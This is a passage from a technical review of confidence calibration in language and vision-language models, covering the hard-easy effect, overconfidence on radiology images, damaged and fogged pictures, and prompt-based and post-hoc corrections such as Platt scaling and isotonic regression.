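In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three text models from 2024 with published human data and found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.8% on high-school biology to 35.0% on expert-level chemistry, but the upper limit on its mean confidence fell only from 97.7% to 83.5%. The comparison with people is loose because Xu and colleagues couldn't get the human study's questions and used others.

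Researchers also dispute how much the human effect reveals about judgement. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that statistics alone can produce most of it. On a question with two options, sensible confidence runs from 50% to 100%. Random error can only lower stated confidence at the top of that range and raise it at the bottom. It therefore creates underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones, even if the underlying judgement is sound.

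Luck in the choice of questions has a similar effect, because the comparison uses accuracy to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose people state 75% confidence on four sets of questions and have a true accuracy of 75% on each. By chance, they may get 80% right on two sets and 70% on the other two. The sets that look hard will then show 5 points of overconfidence and the sets that look easy will show 5 points of underconfidence, even though everyone is perfectly calibrated.

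Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for these problems. Before correction, the gap fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Allowing for the ends of the scale reduced that to 4.1 points, and allowing for luck as well reduced it to 2.0, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out exactly when the effect appears. Let $d$ be the accuracy on a test and $f$ the mean confidence, so that the gap is $f - d$. Across many tests, the covariance of accuracy with the gap is

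$$\mathrm{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \mathrm{sd}(d)\,\big[\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{corr}(d,f) - \mathrm{sd}(d)\big],$$

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. The hard-easy effect is present whenever this is negative, which only requires that $\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{corr}(d,f)$ be smaller than $\mathrm{sd}(d)$. Someone who picks confidence figures at random meets the condition. So does someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck changes the accuracy on a short test without changing the confidence. Merkle concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

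That is a strong objection to treating the mere presence of the effect as a finding, for models as much as for people. The size of the effect is still informative when the tests are large. With 300 questions, luck rarely moves accuracy by more than 6 points, but GPT-4.1 lost 34 points between its easiest and hardest sets. LifeEval removes this kind of luck because it calculates the chance of success instead of counting right answers. Noise at the ends of the scale may explain some of the underconfidence on LifeEval's easiest questions, but not why Claude Haiku 3 stated almost the same confidence whatever the margin.

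The way researchers choose questions also affects how overconfident people or models appear. Juslin and colleagues compiled 35 question sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the world's countries, and 95 sets chosen in some other way. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 72% on the random sets and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 1 percentage point on the random sets and 9 on the others. A visual benchmark made up of questions that models tend to fail would likewise exaggerate their overconfidence in everyday use.

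### Eight models on medical images

General-purpose models make many mistakes on medical images. Byun and colleagues tested eight such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with between 2 and 38 billion parameters. The questions came from three radiology datasets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019) and covered topics such as the organ shown, the type of scan and any abnormality. Of the 2,012 questions, 670 were closed and 1,342 open.

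The main figures measure how consistent a model is across 20 sampled answers, not the confidence it would state to a doctor. A model that misreads a scan the same way all 20 times gets 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap, closed | Gap, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.224 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.214 | 0.400 |
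| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.212 | 0.349 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.162 | 0.249 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.128 | 0.225 |
| InternVL3 38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.067 | 0.294 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.106 | 0.256 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.188 | 0.354 |

All eight models were overconfident on both kinds of question. The most extreme case was Qwen3-VL 32B on the 355 closed questions from SLAKE. It gave the same answer in all 20 runs to practically every question, and about one answer in five was wrong. Agreement between runs therefore could not separate its wrong answers from its correct ones (AUROC 0.500).

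Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 9 points from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but its confidence rose about as much, so the gap between the two stayed almost the same. Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between neighbouring model sizes, some on all the questions and some on a single question type. The larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven.

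The result for InternVL3 is less clear. Its 38-billion-parameter version was less accurate than the 8-billion one, mostly because it answered only 17.4% of the open questions in VQA-Med-2019 correctly, compared with 41.7% for the smaller model. Such a large drop within one family is odd, and the grading model may have marked some of the larger model's answers wrong because of their wording. On closed questions, which don't need a grading model, InternVL3's gap shrank steadily with size, from 0.162 to 0.067. LLaVA-NeXT's grew from 0.106 to 0.188, so the effect of size on closed questions isn't consistent across families either.

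Every model had a larger gap on open questions than on closed ones. Byun and colleagues suggest that a fixed choice such as yes or no constrains the model in a way that free text doesn't. The greater difficulty of open questions is at least as good an explanation. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 72% on closed questions and 47% on open ones, while confidence fell only from 88% to 77%. As in LifeEval, confidence fell on harder questions, but not by enough. The strict grading of open answers probably adds to the difference.

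### What the models state about medical images

Byun and colleagues also asked each model to give a percentage with its answer. The table compares the ECE of these stated figures with the ECE of agreement:

| Model | Closed, agreement | Closed, stated | Open, agreement | Open, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.356 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.219 | 0.184 | 0.401 | 0.363 |
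| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.219 | 0.155 | 0.351 | 0.321 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.181 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.151 | 0.169 | 0.230 | 0.353 |
| InternVL3 38B | 0.106 | 0.150 | 0.294 | 0.407 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.122 | 0.376 | 0.259 | 0.541 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.355 | 0.556 |

Stated confidence was worse than agreement for every InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT model, often by a wide margin. For Qwen3-VL, stated confidence was usually better, because 20 samples from the same model varied so little.

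The finding that size doesn't help applies less well to stated confidence, whose ECE on closed questions fell as models got larger in all three families. For Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, higher accuracy could explain most or all of the improvement. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on these questions was about the same at both sizes in the sampling runs, so the larger version probably stated lower confidence. On open questions, only Qwen3-VL improved steadily with size, and the largest models in the other two families did about as badly as the smallest.

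Even where the error was smaller, stated confidence only weakly separated wrong answers from correct ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 on closed questions and from 0.54 to 0.71 on open ones. A radiologist who rechecked only the answers with the lowest stated confidence would miss many of the wrong ones.

### Does medicine add overconfidence of its own?

A model that gets only 60% of medical questions right will look overconfident if it states its usual confidence of 90% or more. Byun and colleagues tested only medical images, so their results don't show whether such a model would be less overconfident on questions about everyday photographs that it gets wrong just as often.

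The right comparison would use the same model, prompt, answer format, grading and measure of confidence on medical and ordinary images, with both sets of questions chosen so that the model has the same accuracy $A$ on each. If $C$ is the mean confidence on each set, accuracy cancels out of the difference between the two gaps:

$$(C_{\text{medical}} - A) - (C_{\text{ordinary}} - A) = C_{\text{medical}} - C_{\text{ordinary}}$$

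If the model is 92% confident on the scans and 85% confident on equally hard photographs, the medical content adds 7 points of overconfidence. Researchers would have to match the questions using one set of runs and measure the gap on another, because lucky and unlucky answers would otherwise distort the match. Juslin and colleagues made a similar comparison in their human data. Among hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 points on randomly drawn questions and 10 on the others, so something besides difficulty affected the gap.

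The available comparisons for vision-language models are rough, and their results conflict. Qwen3-VL 8B answered 52.5% of the open medical questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.401 for agreement. Its accuracy was similar on the ordinary pictures of OK-VQA, but its ECE was 0.199. This large gap may not reflect an effect of medical images, because the two ECEs were measured differently. The OK-VQA figure comes from token probabilities, which count a single wording, while Byun and colleagues grouped medical answers with the same meaning.

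Stated confidence gives the opposite impression. InternVL3 78B's mean stated confidence on MMMU-Pro was at most 94%. For InternVL3 38B on open medical questions, the upper limit is about 84%, assuming the model was as accurate when stating its confidence as it was in the sampling runs. If anything, the smaller model stated lower confidence on medical images than the larger one did on academic questions, though the models and question formats differ.

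A text-only result also suggests that accuracy may explain most of the difference between subjects. Xu and colleagues put expert-level questions in three sciences to GPT-4o with the same prompt:

| Subject | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 68.6% | 0.201 | 88.7% |
| Physics | 43.3% | 0.434 | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 35.0% | 0.485 | 83.5% |

GPT-4o's ECE was far higher in chemistry than in biology because it gave more wrong answers in chemistry, even though its confidence there was probably slightly lower.

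On medical images, the models differ in how well their confidence adjusts to harder questions. Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3 8B were both more than 20 points less accurate on open questions from VQA-Med-2019 than on those from SLAKE. Qwen3-VL's agreement fell by only 5 points, so its gap grew from 0.331 to 0.486. InternVL3's agreement fell by 24 points, slightly more than its accuracy, and its gap stayed at about 0.2. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score would therefore bring InternVL3's average confidence close to its accuracy on both datasets, but leave Qwen3-VL overconfident by 13 points on SLAKE and 29 on VQA-Med-2019.

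## Content shown as an image and degraded pictures

### The same problem as a picture and as text

A model's confidence should depend on how much it can get from the picture. One way to test this is to keep the problem the same and change only whether the model sees it or reads it. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* does this with IsoBench, a benchmark that presents each problem in both forms. For example, a model sees either a plotted function or its formula, and either a drawing of a network or a table of its connections. These are some of the overall results for stated confidence:

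| Model | Accuracy, image | Accuracy, text | ECE, image | ECE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.7% | 78.2% | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 78B | 54.1% | 76.8% | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| o1 | 69.0% | 87.2% | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 85.9% | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.2% | 44.2% | 0.389 | 0.470 |
| o3 | 79.5% | 89.7% | 0.037 | 0.081 |

Most models were much worse calibrated on images, which Xuan and colleagues interpret as a gap between the two modalities. Lower accuracy explains nearly all of the difference, just as it does when questions get harder. Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 24.5 points less accurate on images, and its ECE was 23.1 points higher. Thirteen of the 14 models were less accurate on images. ECE rose for 12 of them, always by less than accuracy fell, and went down for o3. Qwen2-VL 7B, the only model that was more accurate on images, was also better calibrated.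 The models make more mistakes on images and hardly lower their confidence, but images don't seem to make them more confident.

Apart from Qwen2-VL 7B, only o3 had a lower ECE on images than on text, and this is because o3 was underconfident on text. It got 99.3% of the written mathematics problems right, with an ECE of 0.075. A model that makes so few mistakes has almost no room for overconfidence, so its mean confidence must have been about 92% or 93%. The same level of confidence is closer to the model's accuracy on harder problems. But o3 also lowered its confidence on images. On the algorithm problems, its accuracy was 13.8 points lower with images, and its mean confidence was between 2 and 12 points lower.

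Stated confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones less well on images. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an AUROC of 0.550 on images and 0.734 on text, and GPT-4.1 had 0.569 and 0.773. Much of this difference comes from pooling four subjects. In text form, Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 99.1% of the mathematics problems right but 41.1% of the games, so stating slightly lower confidence on games was enough to raise the overall AUROC. Within single subjects the differences were much smaller. On games, for example, the AUROC was 0.662 on images and 0.715 on text.

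The image and written versions aren't equally difficult, even though they have the same content. In one chemistry problem, the model sees two containers of green particles and has to decide which solution is more concentrated. In the written version, it can read that both contain the same volume and the same number of particles, so it doesn't have to count them. A well-calibrated model would account for the extra step of counting in its confidence when it works from the picture.

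### Questions printed inside the image

Xuan and colleagues also used a version of MMMU-Pro in which the question and its ten options appear inside the image. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.321 to 0.373. For o3, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 67.6%, and ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.077.

Printing the question in the image lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and raised ECE by 5.9, averaged over the 14 models, so stated confidence again barely changed. AUROC changed by less than 0.04 for every model, which means confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

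### Noise, blur and compression

Another kind of test keeps the question fixed and damages the picture. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five severity levels. They asked 36 easy questions about everyday photographs, along with 29 hard questions and 13 counting tasks from Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's Japanese photographs. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

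On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable and above accuracy throughout. The only steep rises in ECE on these questions were for Claude and Gemini under Gaussian noise. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened under all three kinds of damage. A straight line through the severity levels explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE on the hard questions and 11% to 93% on the easy ones, which indicates how steadily ECE rose rather than how much.

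In individual answers, stated confidence sometimes fell as the picture got worse, but not reliably. Claude recognised a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. As the blur increased, it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", and its confidence fell to 70%. At the next level of blur, it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy, with 75% confidence. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly identified an ear tag in the clean picture with 95% confidence. At the third level of noise, it said with 100% confidence that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

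At the highest noise level, GPT-4V declined to answer the sheep question and gave a confidence of 30%. Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy and confidence figures. This probably makes confidence look less responsive to image damage than it was, because a model is most likely to state low confidence when it refuses. Excluding refusals also leaves fewer answers at the highest severities. Small samples inflate ECE, and each condition had at most 36 questions, so some of the rise in ECE could come from the shrinking sample.

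The counting tasks can't show the effect of damage because the models already did badly on the original pictures. At every severity of damage, their 95% intervals usually contained the right count less than 25% of the time. The models rarely refused to answer, even when they could only guess. Out of 208 requests each, GPT-4V refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

### Photographs in fog

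Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, ran a much larger test. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify the object inside a red box, with four options. If $J$ is the brightness of a point $z$ metres away, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $V$ is the visibility in metres, the brightness in the foggy picture is

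$$I = tJ + (1-t)A, \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}.$$

The factor $t$ is the share of the original contrast that survives. For an object 14 metres away, it is 42% when the visibility is 62.5 metres and 3% when it is 15.6 metres. Qwen3-VL-2B got 99% of the questions right on clear photographs, 97% at 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres, which is no better than chance. These are the results in the thickest fog, with a visibility of about 2 metres:

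| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog | Token confidence, fog | Stated confidence, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | none readable |

A plain grey image produced almost the same figures, so the models gave these answers with almost no visual information. General knowledge couldn't justify their confidence either, because Fauzan and Surya chose the wrong options so that always picking the most common object would be right only 29% of the time. A calibrated model's mean confidence would therefore have been between 25% and 30%. Only SmolVLM2's token confidence came close, but it was too low in light fog, at 70% when the model was right 86% of the time.

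Fauzan and Surya count a model's confidence as responding to the fog only if it falls at least halfway from its level on clear pictures to 25%. A model that starts near 100% would have to fall to about 62%, so InternVL3.5's 68% in the fog, though far too high, could still be a considerable drop.

Token confidence helped find mistakes only while something in the image was still visible to the model. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of token confidence was 0.98 at 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 in the thickest fog. This fits *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, which found that token confidence often detected errors that stated confidence missed on damaged photographs.

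Asking the models to be cautious didn't fix their stated confidence. On 300 of the photographs, Fauzan and Surya told the models to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B's mean stated confidence was 96% with this instruction and 90% without it.

But the same model could decline when given that option, and how often it did so depended heavily on the form of the question. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, it chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions. When the option was just "I don't know", the figure was 53%. On a yes/no version of the task, it almost never declined. It answered "No" to nearly everything in the thickest fog, with a token confidence of about 100%, although half the correct answers were "Yes".

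Standard levels of image damage may be too mild to test whether a model's confidence falls when it should. Fauzan and Surya estimated that the five fog levels of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to a typical visibility of between 110 and 55 metres. Qwen3-VL-2B still answered 97% or 98% of the questions correctly at all five levels, so high confidence was appropriate throughout.

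### Two noise experiments that seem to conflict

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du and colleagues gradually added noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but mean confidence barely changed. This result led them to train a model on pairs of clean and noisy images. They published the results of the noise experiment only as a curve, without numerical values.

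Chen and colleagues found that noise did lower confidence. They showed models pictures of living things with different amounts of Gaussian noise and asked about the organisms' habits. Noisier pictures led to lower option probabilities on multiple-choice questions and more varied answers to open ones. Adding sentences that described the organism restored confidence, and faster when the picture was noisier.

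These results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues show that confidence falls, but they report no accuracy for the noisy pictures, so confidence may have fallen much less than accuracy. If noise lowered accuracy by 40 points and confidence by 5, it would be correct to say both that confidence fell, as Chen and colleagues report, and that it barely moved, as Du and colleagues report.

The measures also differ. Chen and colleagues used the probability of the chosen option. For a reply of $T$ tokens, Du and colleagues took the $k$ most likely tokens at each position and averaged their log-probabilities:

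$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

A higher value means more confidence, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very small probabilities and large negative logarithms. Du and colleagues say the opposite in one sentence, but in their examples they treat 17.3 as high confidence and 15.2 as low.

This average can hide a large change in confidence. Suppose $k$ is 10, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the other eight have negligible probabilities, with logarithms of −17. The value for that position is 13.9. If the top two probabilities change to 60% and 40%, it falls only to 13.7. The answer may also be just one token in a long reply of mostly predictable words.

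Averages of token probabilities are especially hard to interpret for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Du and colleagues trained. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the geometric mean of its token probabilities stayed at about 0.999 on a set of everyday visual questions. An average that doesn't change is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence in its answer didn't change, and no evidence about the percentage the model would have stated.

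Du and colleagues do publish figures for a related test on MathVision, where noise had a much smaller effect, raising the untrained model's ECE only from 0.646 to 0.662. If the model was overconfident throughout, its accuracy can't have fallen more than about 2 points further than its confidence did. The model was right only about 23% of the time on clean MathVision pictures, so it had little accuracy to lose.

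The choice of model matters too. In the fog experiment, Fauzan and Surya gave all five models the same task and measured their option probabilities the same way, though one model saw only the first 600 photographs and another only the first 400. SmolVLM2's confidence fell to 38%, while Qwen3-VL-4B's stayed at 84%. Differences between models could therefore produce both results even when confidence is measured the same way.

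The location of the noise is another possible explanation, since Du and colleagues damaged key regions and Chen and colleagues damaged the whole picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* compares these two kinds of damage using blur. It measures how far the probabilities of the next token move between the original image $x$ and the blurred image $x'$:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_a p(a \mid x, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid x, q)}{p(a \mid x', q)}$$

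When only the region relevant to the question was blurred, the measure of change in Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probabilities stayed below 0.05 on 41.5% of 200 samples, compared with only 6% when the whole image was blurred. Local damage therefore often has much less effect on the probabilities. However, a value below 0.05 can still reflect a noticeable change, since a fall from 90% to 80% confidence with two options gives only 0.04 on this measure.

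This can't fully explain Du and colleagues' curve, however. If the probabilities had hardly moved, the model would have kept giving the same answers and its accuracy wouldn't have dropped sharply. The difference in measure explains the curve better, because an average over the whole reply can stay flat while the answer changes.

Damage to an image does not always lower token confidence. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 kinds of damage. The questions were chosen because damage tended to change the answers of three small models. In some cases damage spread probability more evenly across the answer options, and in others it concentrated probability on a wrong answer. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy but made confidence match correctness less closely. Average confidence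 over many questions can stay flat because increases and decreases cancel out.

Researchers could settle this by running one model on the same noisy pictures, with the noise in each place in turn, and reporting accuracy, option probability and the average probability over the reply. They could also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, to see whether it follows any of these measures.

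### When the model can guess without the picture

A useless picture doesn't always call for low confidence. A calibrated model should give the probability that its best answer is right, based on everything it still has to go on. If the picture contributes nothing, that probability comes from the question $q$ and general knowledge:

$$c = \max_a P(a \mid q)$$

When a picture gets worse, a model should become less confident only if its accuracy falls. Suppose it has to name the colour of a banana in a completely black picture. If bananas are yellow in 90% of such questions, it should answer "yellow" with 90% confidence. The largest system that Lee and colleagues tested got 42.3% of the MMMU-Pro questions right without the pictures, so its mean confidence in that test should have been about 42%.

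The right confidence level can also depend on the prompt. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered questions from MMMU-Pro and two biomedical benchmarks without their images. It was less accurate when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was given only the question. A calibrated model would therefore state lower confidence in the first case.

A calibrated guess can still mislead a user who assumes the model looked at the picture. Suppose an X-ray fails to load and 90% of the patients at a clinic have normal scans. A model that answers "normal" with 90% confidence each time this happens is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor learns nothing about the particular patient from its answer. The model should also report that the scan is missing, because the doctor can't tell this from the percentage alone.

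## Correcting confidence without retraining the model

The easiest way to correct an overconfident model is to change how the prompt asks for its confidence. Another is to adjust the stated confidence afterwards, using a formula fitted on questions with known answers. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a user can often apply both through a company's ordinary interface.

### Different ways of asking

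Byun and colleagues tried several prompts for stated confidence on their 2,012 radiology questions. The plain one asked for an answer and a percentage. Others told the model to reason first, warned it that it would be punished for confident wrong answers, or asked for three guesses with probabilities adding up to 100%. These are the ECEs on open questions:

| Model | Plain | Reason first | Warning | Three guesses |
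|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.414 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.363 | 0.376 | 0.381 | 0.420 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.321 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.295 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.421 | 0.488 | 0.433 | 0.393 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.359 | 0.140 |
| InternVL3 38B | 0.407 | 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.541 | 0.495 | 0.568 | 0.507 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 0.556 | 0.456 | 0.565 | 0.283 |

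The warning made calibration slightly worse for all eight models. Fauzan and Surya had a similar result in their fog experiment, where asking a small model to be cautious didn't lower its stated confidence.

Asking for three guesses should help in principle, because a model that assigns probability to alternatives has less left for its top answer. It lowered ECE for six of the eight models on open questions, and by more than half for InternVL3 8B. On closed questions it raised ECE for six of the eight, from 0.150 to 0.407 for InternVL3 38B. The closed questions were all yes/no, so a third guess made little sense. Byun and colleagues correctly conclude that no prompt improves calibration consistently, but some of the inconsistency comes from using the same prompt on questions it doesn't suit.

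They also had models review their answers in a separate message. On open questions this gave very high ECEs, between 0.74 and 0.91, probably because of a grading problem. InternVL3 8B's ECE of 0.906 means that the judge accepted at most 9.4% of its answers, although the model got 54% right in the main experiment. The judge accepted none of LLaVA-NeXT 34B's open answers. The first message didn't ask for a short answer, and the replies were about twice as long as with the plain prompt, so the judge may have rejected correct answers that came inside longer sentences. On closed questions, which need no judge, reviewing lowered InternVL3 38B's ECE from 0.150 to 0.117 but raised Qwen3-VL 2B's from 0.200 to 0.306.

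A prompt can also improve ECE by making the model more accurate. Dang and colleagues told a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to act as a "cautious and humble expert", and its ECE on MMBench was 0.067. With a prompt that told it to assess each option internally first, the ECE was 0.205. Accuracy was 80.4% with the expert prompt and 68.6% with the other. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 87% with the expert prompt and 89% with the other. If it was close to those limits, the model was about equally confident with both prompts, and the expert prompt gave a lower ECE mainly because the model was more accurate.

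*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* proposes a prompt designed for pictures. It works in two stages, getting the model's confidence in the visual part of the task before the final answer and overall confidence. Xuan and colleagues report better calibration than with requests for several guesses or for self-reflection. The idea fits the errors they found on IsoBench, where Qwen2.5-VL 72B solved 78.2% of the problems as text but only 53.7% as images. Suppose that it solves a correctly read image as often as the text version and always fails when it misreads one. Then

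$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{reads the image correctly}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{reads it correctly}),$$

and the model must read about 0.537 / 0.782 = 69% of the images correctly. A visual confidence averaging 69% would remove the extra overconfidence on images. However, the model has to state that figure too, and nothing guarantees that it judges its eyesight better than its answers.

### Interrogating the model

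In their 2025 study of medical images, Du and colleagues combined several prompts into an interrogation. The model answers, then faces a warning about punishment, a challenge to its answer and a request to explain it. A second language model reads the exchange and assesses how much confidence the answer deserves. The method lowered ECE by an average of 40% over three medical datasets. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B on VQA-RAD, the results were:

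| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.411 | 0.510 |
| Explanation | 0.362 | 0.543 |
| Punishment and explanation | 0.395 | 0.551 |
| Full interrogation | 0.209 | 0.569 |

The single prompts ran without the second model, so the table doesn't separate that model's effect from the effect of the extra questions. The interrogation improved the overall level of confidence much more than it improved how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The AUROC for that ranking was 0.569, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

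On MedVLM-R1, the reasoning model trained on medical images, the full method lowered ECE from 0.305 to 0.141. A single prompt asking for several guesses lowered it to 0.184, about three quarters of the improvement for far less work. The warning alone again worsened calibration, raising ECE to 0.334.

### Fitting a correction to labelled answers

Post-hoc calibration starts with a set of questions whose correct answers are known. The model answers them, and a fitting procedure estimates a function that converts the model's confidence into the chance that its answer is right. The same function then adjusts the model's confidence in later answers.

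Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper, applies to token confidence. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give the top option a probability of 81% before scaling. Dividing them by $T = 2$ gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the top option's probability to 55%. The fitting procedure picks the $T$ that gives the correct options in the labelled set the highest probability overall. Since the largest logit remains the largest, the model's answers don't change.

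With more than two options, temperature scaling can still change which questions the model is most confident about. For example, a model might give 64% to its answer on one question and 12% to each of three alternatives. On another question, it might give 60% to its answer, 40% to one alternative and almost nothing to the rest. With $T = 2$, the 64% becomes 43% and the 60% becomes 55%, which reverses their order. AUROC can therefore move a little in either direction.

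This $T$ is different from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Dang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured stated confidence. One model's ECE on MMMU-Pro fell from about 0.56 to 0.46, but the ECE of four others barely changed. They didn't test temperature scaling in that experiment, so these results aren't evidence against it.

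Stated confidence comes without logits, but Platt scaling needs only a single number per answer. It fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$q = \sigma\big(a\,\ell(c) + b\big), \qquad \ell(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence, $q$ is the corrected one, $\ell(c)$ is the log-odds of $c$, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is −1. A confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, and halving that and subtracting 1 gives 0.47, which is a probability of about 62%. A confidence of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which the same calculation changes to −0.31, or about 42%.

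Fitting chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, applied here to whether each answer was right. At the minimum, the average of $q$ equals the accuracy on the labelled questions, because otherwise a small change in the intercept would lower the loss. Platt scaling therefore eliminates the overconfidence gap on those questions. For the 100-answer example that illustrated ECE, the best fit has a slope of 0.54 and an intercept of −0.75. It changes 95% confidence to 70% and 80% confidence to 50%, which match the accuracy at each level.

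If the correction has a positive slope, the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The correction can still improve decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. For example, if a model states its confidence as either 95% or 80%, someone who rechecks every answer below 50% would recheck nothing. If the correction lowers 80% to 42%, they would recheck all the answers originally given at 80%.

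Platt scaling assumes a particular curve, while isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never goes down. It starts from the accuracy at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels wherever a higher confidence has a lower accuracy. Suppose there are 20 answers at each of four levels:

| Original confidence | Accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 55% |
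| 90% | 50% | 55% |
| 95% | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy is lower for answers given at 90% confidence than for those at 80%, so isotonic regression assigns both groups their joint accuracy of 55%. The resulting tie can shift AUROC slightly. Because isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, it is also more likely than Platt scaling to fit chance patterns in a small labelled set.

### Results on medical images

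Byun and colleagues tested these corrections with five-fold cross-validation, fitting them on one part of the questions and measuring the error on another. These are averages for the stated confidence of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Questions | Measure | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | ECE | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Closed | ACE | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
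| Open | ECE | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Open | ACE | 0.418 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

A simple formula reduced ECE far more than any of the prompts did. Asking for three guesses, for example, only lowered the average ECE on open questions to 0.356.

Measured by ACE, which Byun and colleagues prefer, an error of about 0.1 remains, so the corrections look much less complete than they do under ECE. Most of this error may be noise. Each fold has about 134 closed questions, so ten equal bins would hold about 13 each. Even if confidence were perfectly calibrated, chance would put a typical bin's accuracy about 9 points away from its confidence. For open questions, with twice as many in each fold, the gap would be about 8 points. ECE is less affected by this noise when the corrected confidences fall into a few large bins, although grouping them this way can also hide errors.

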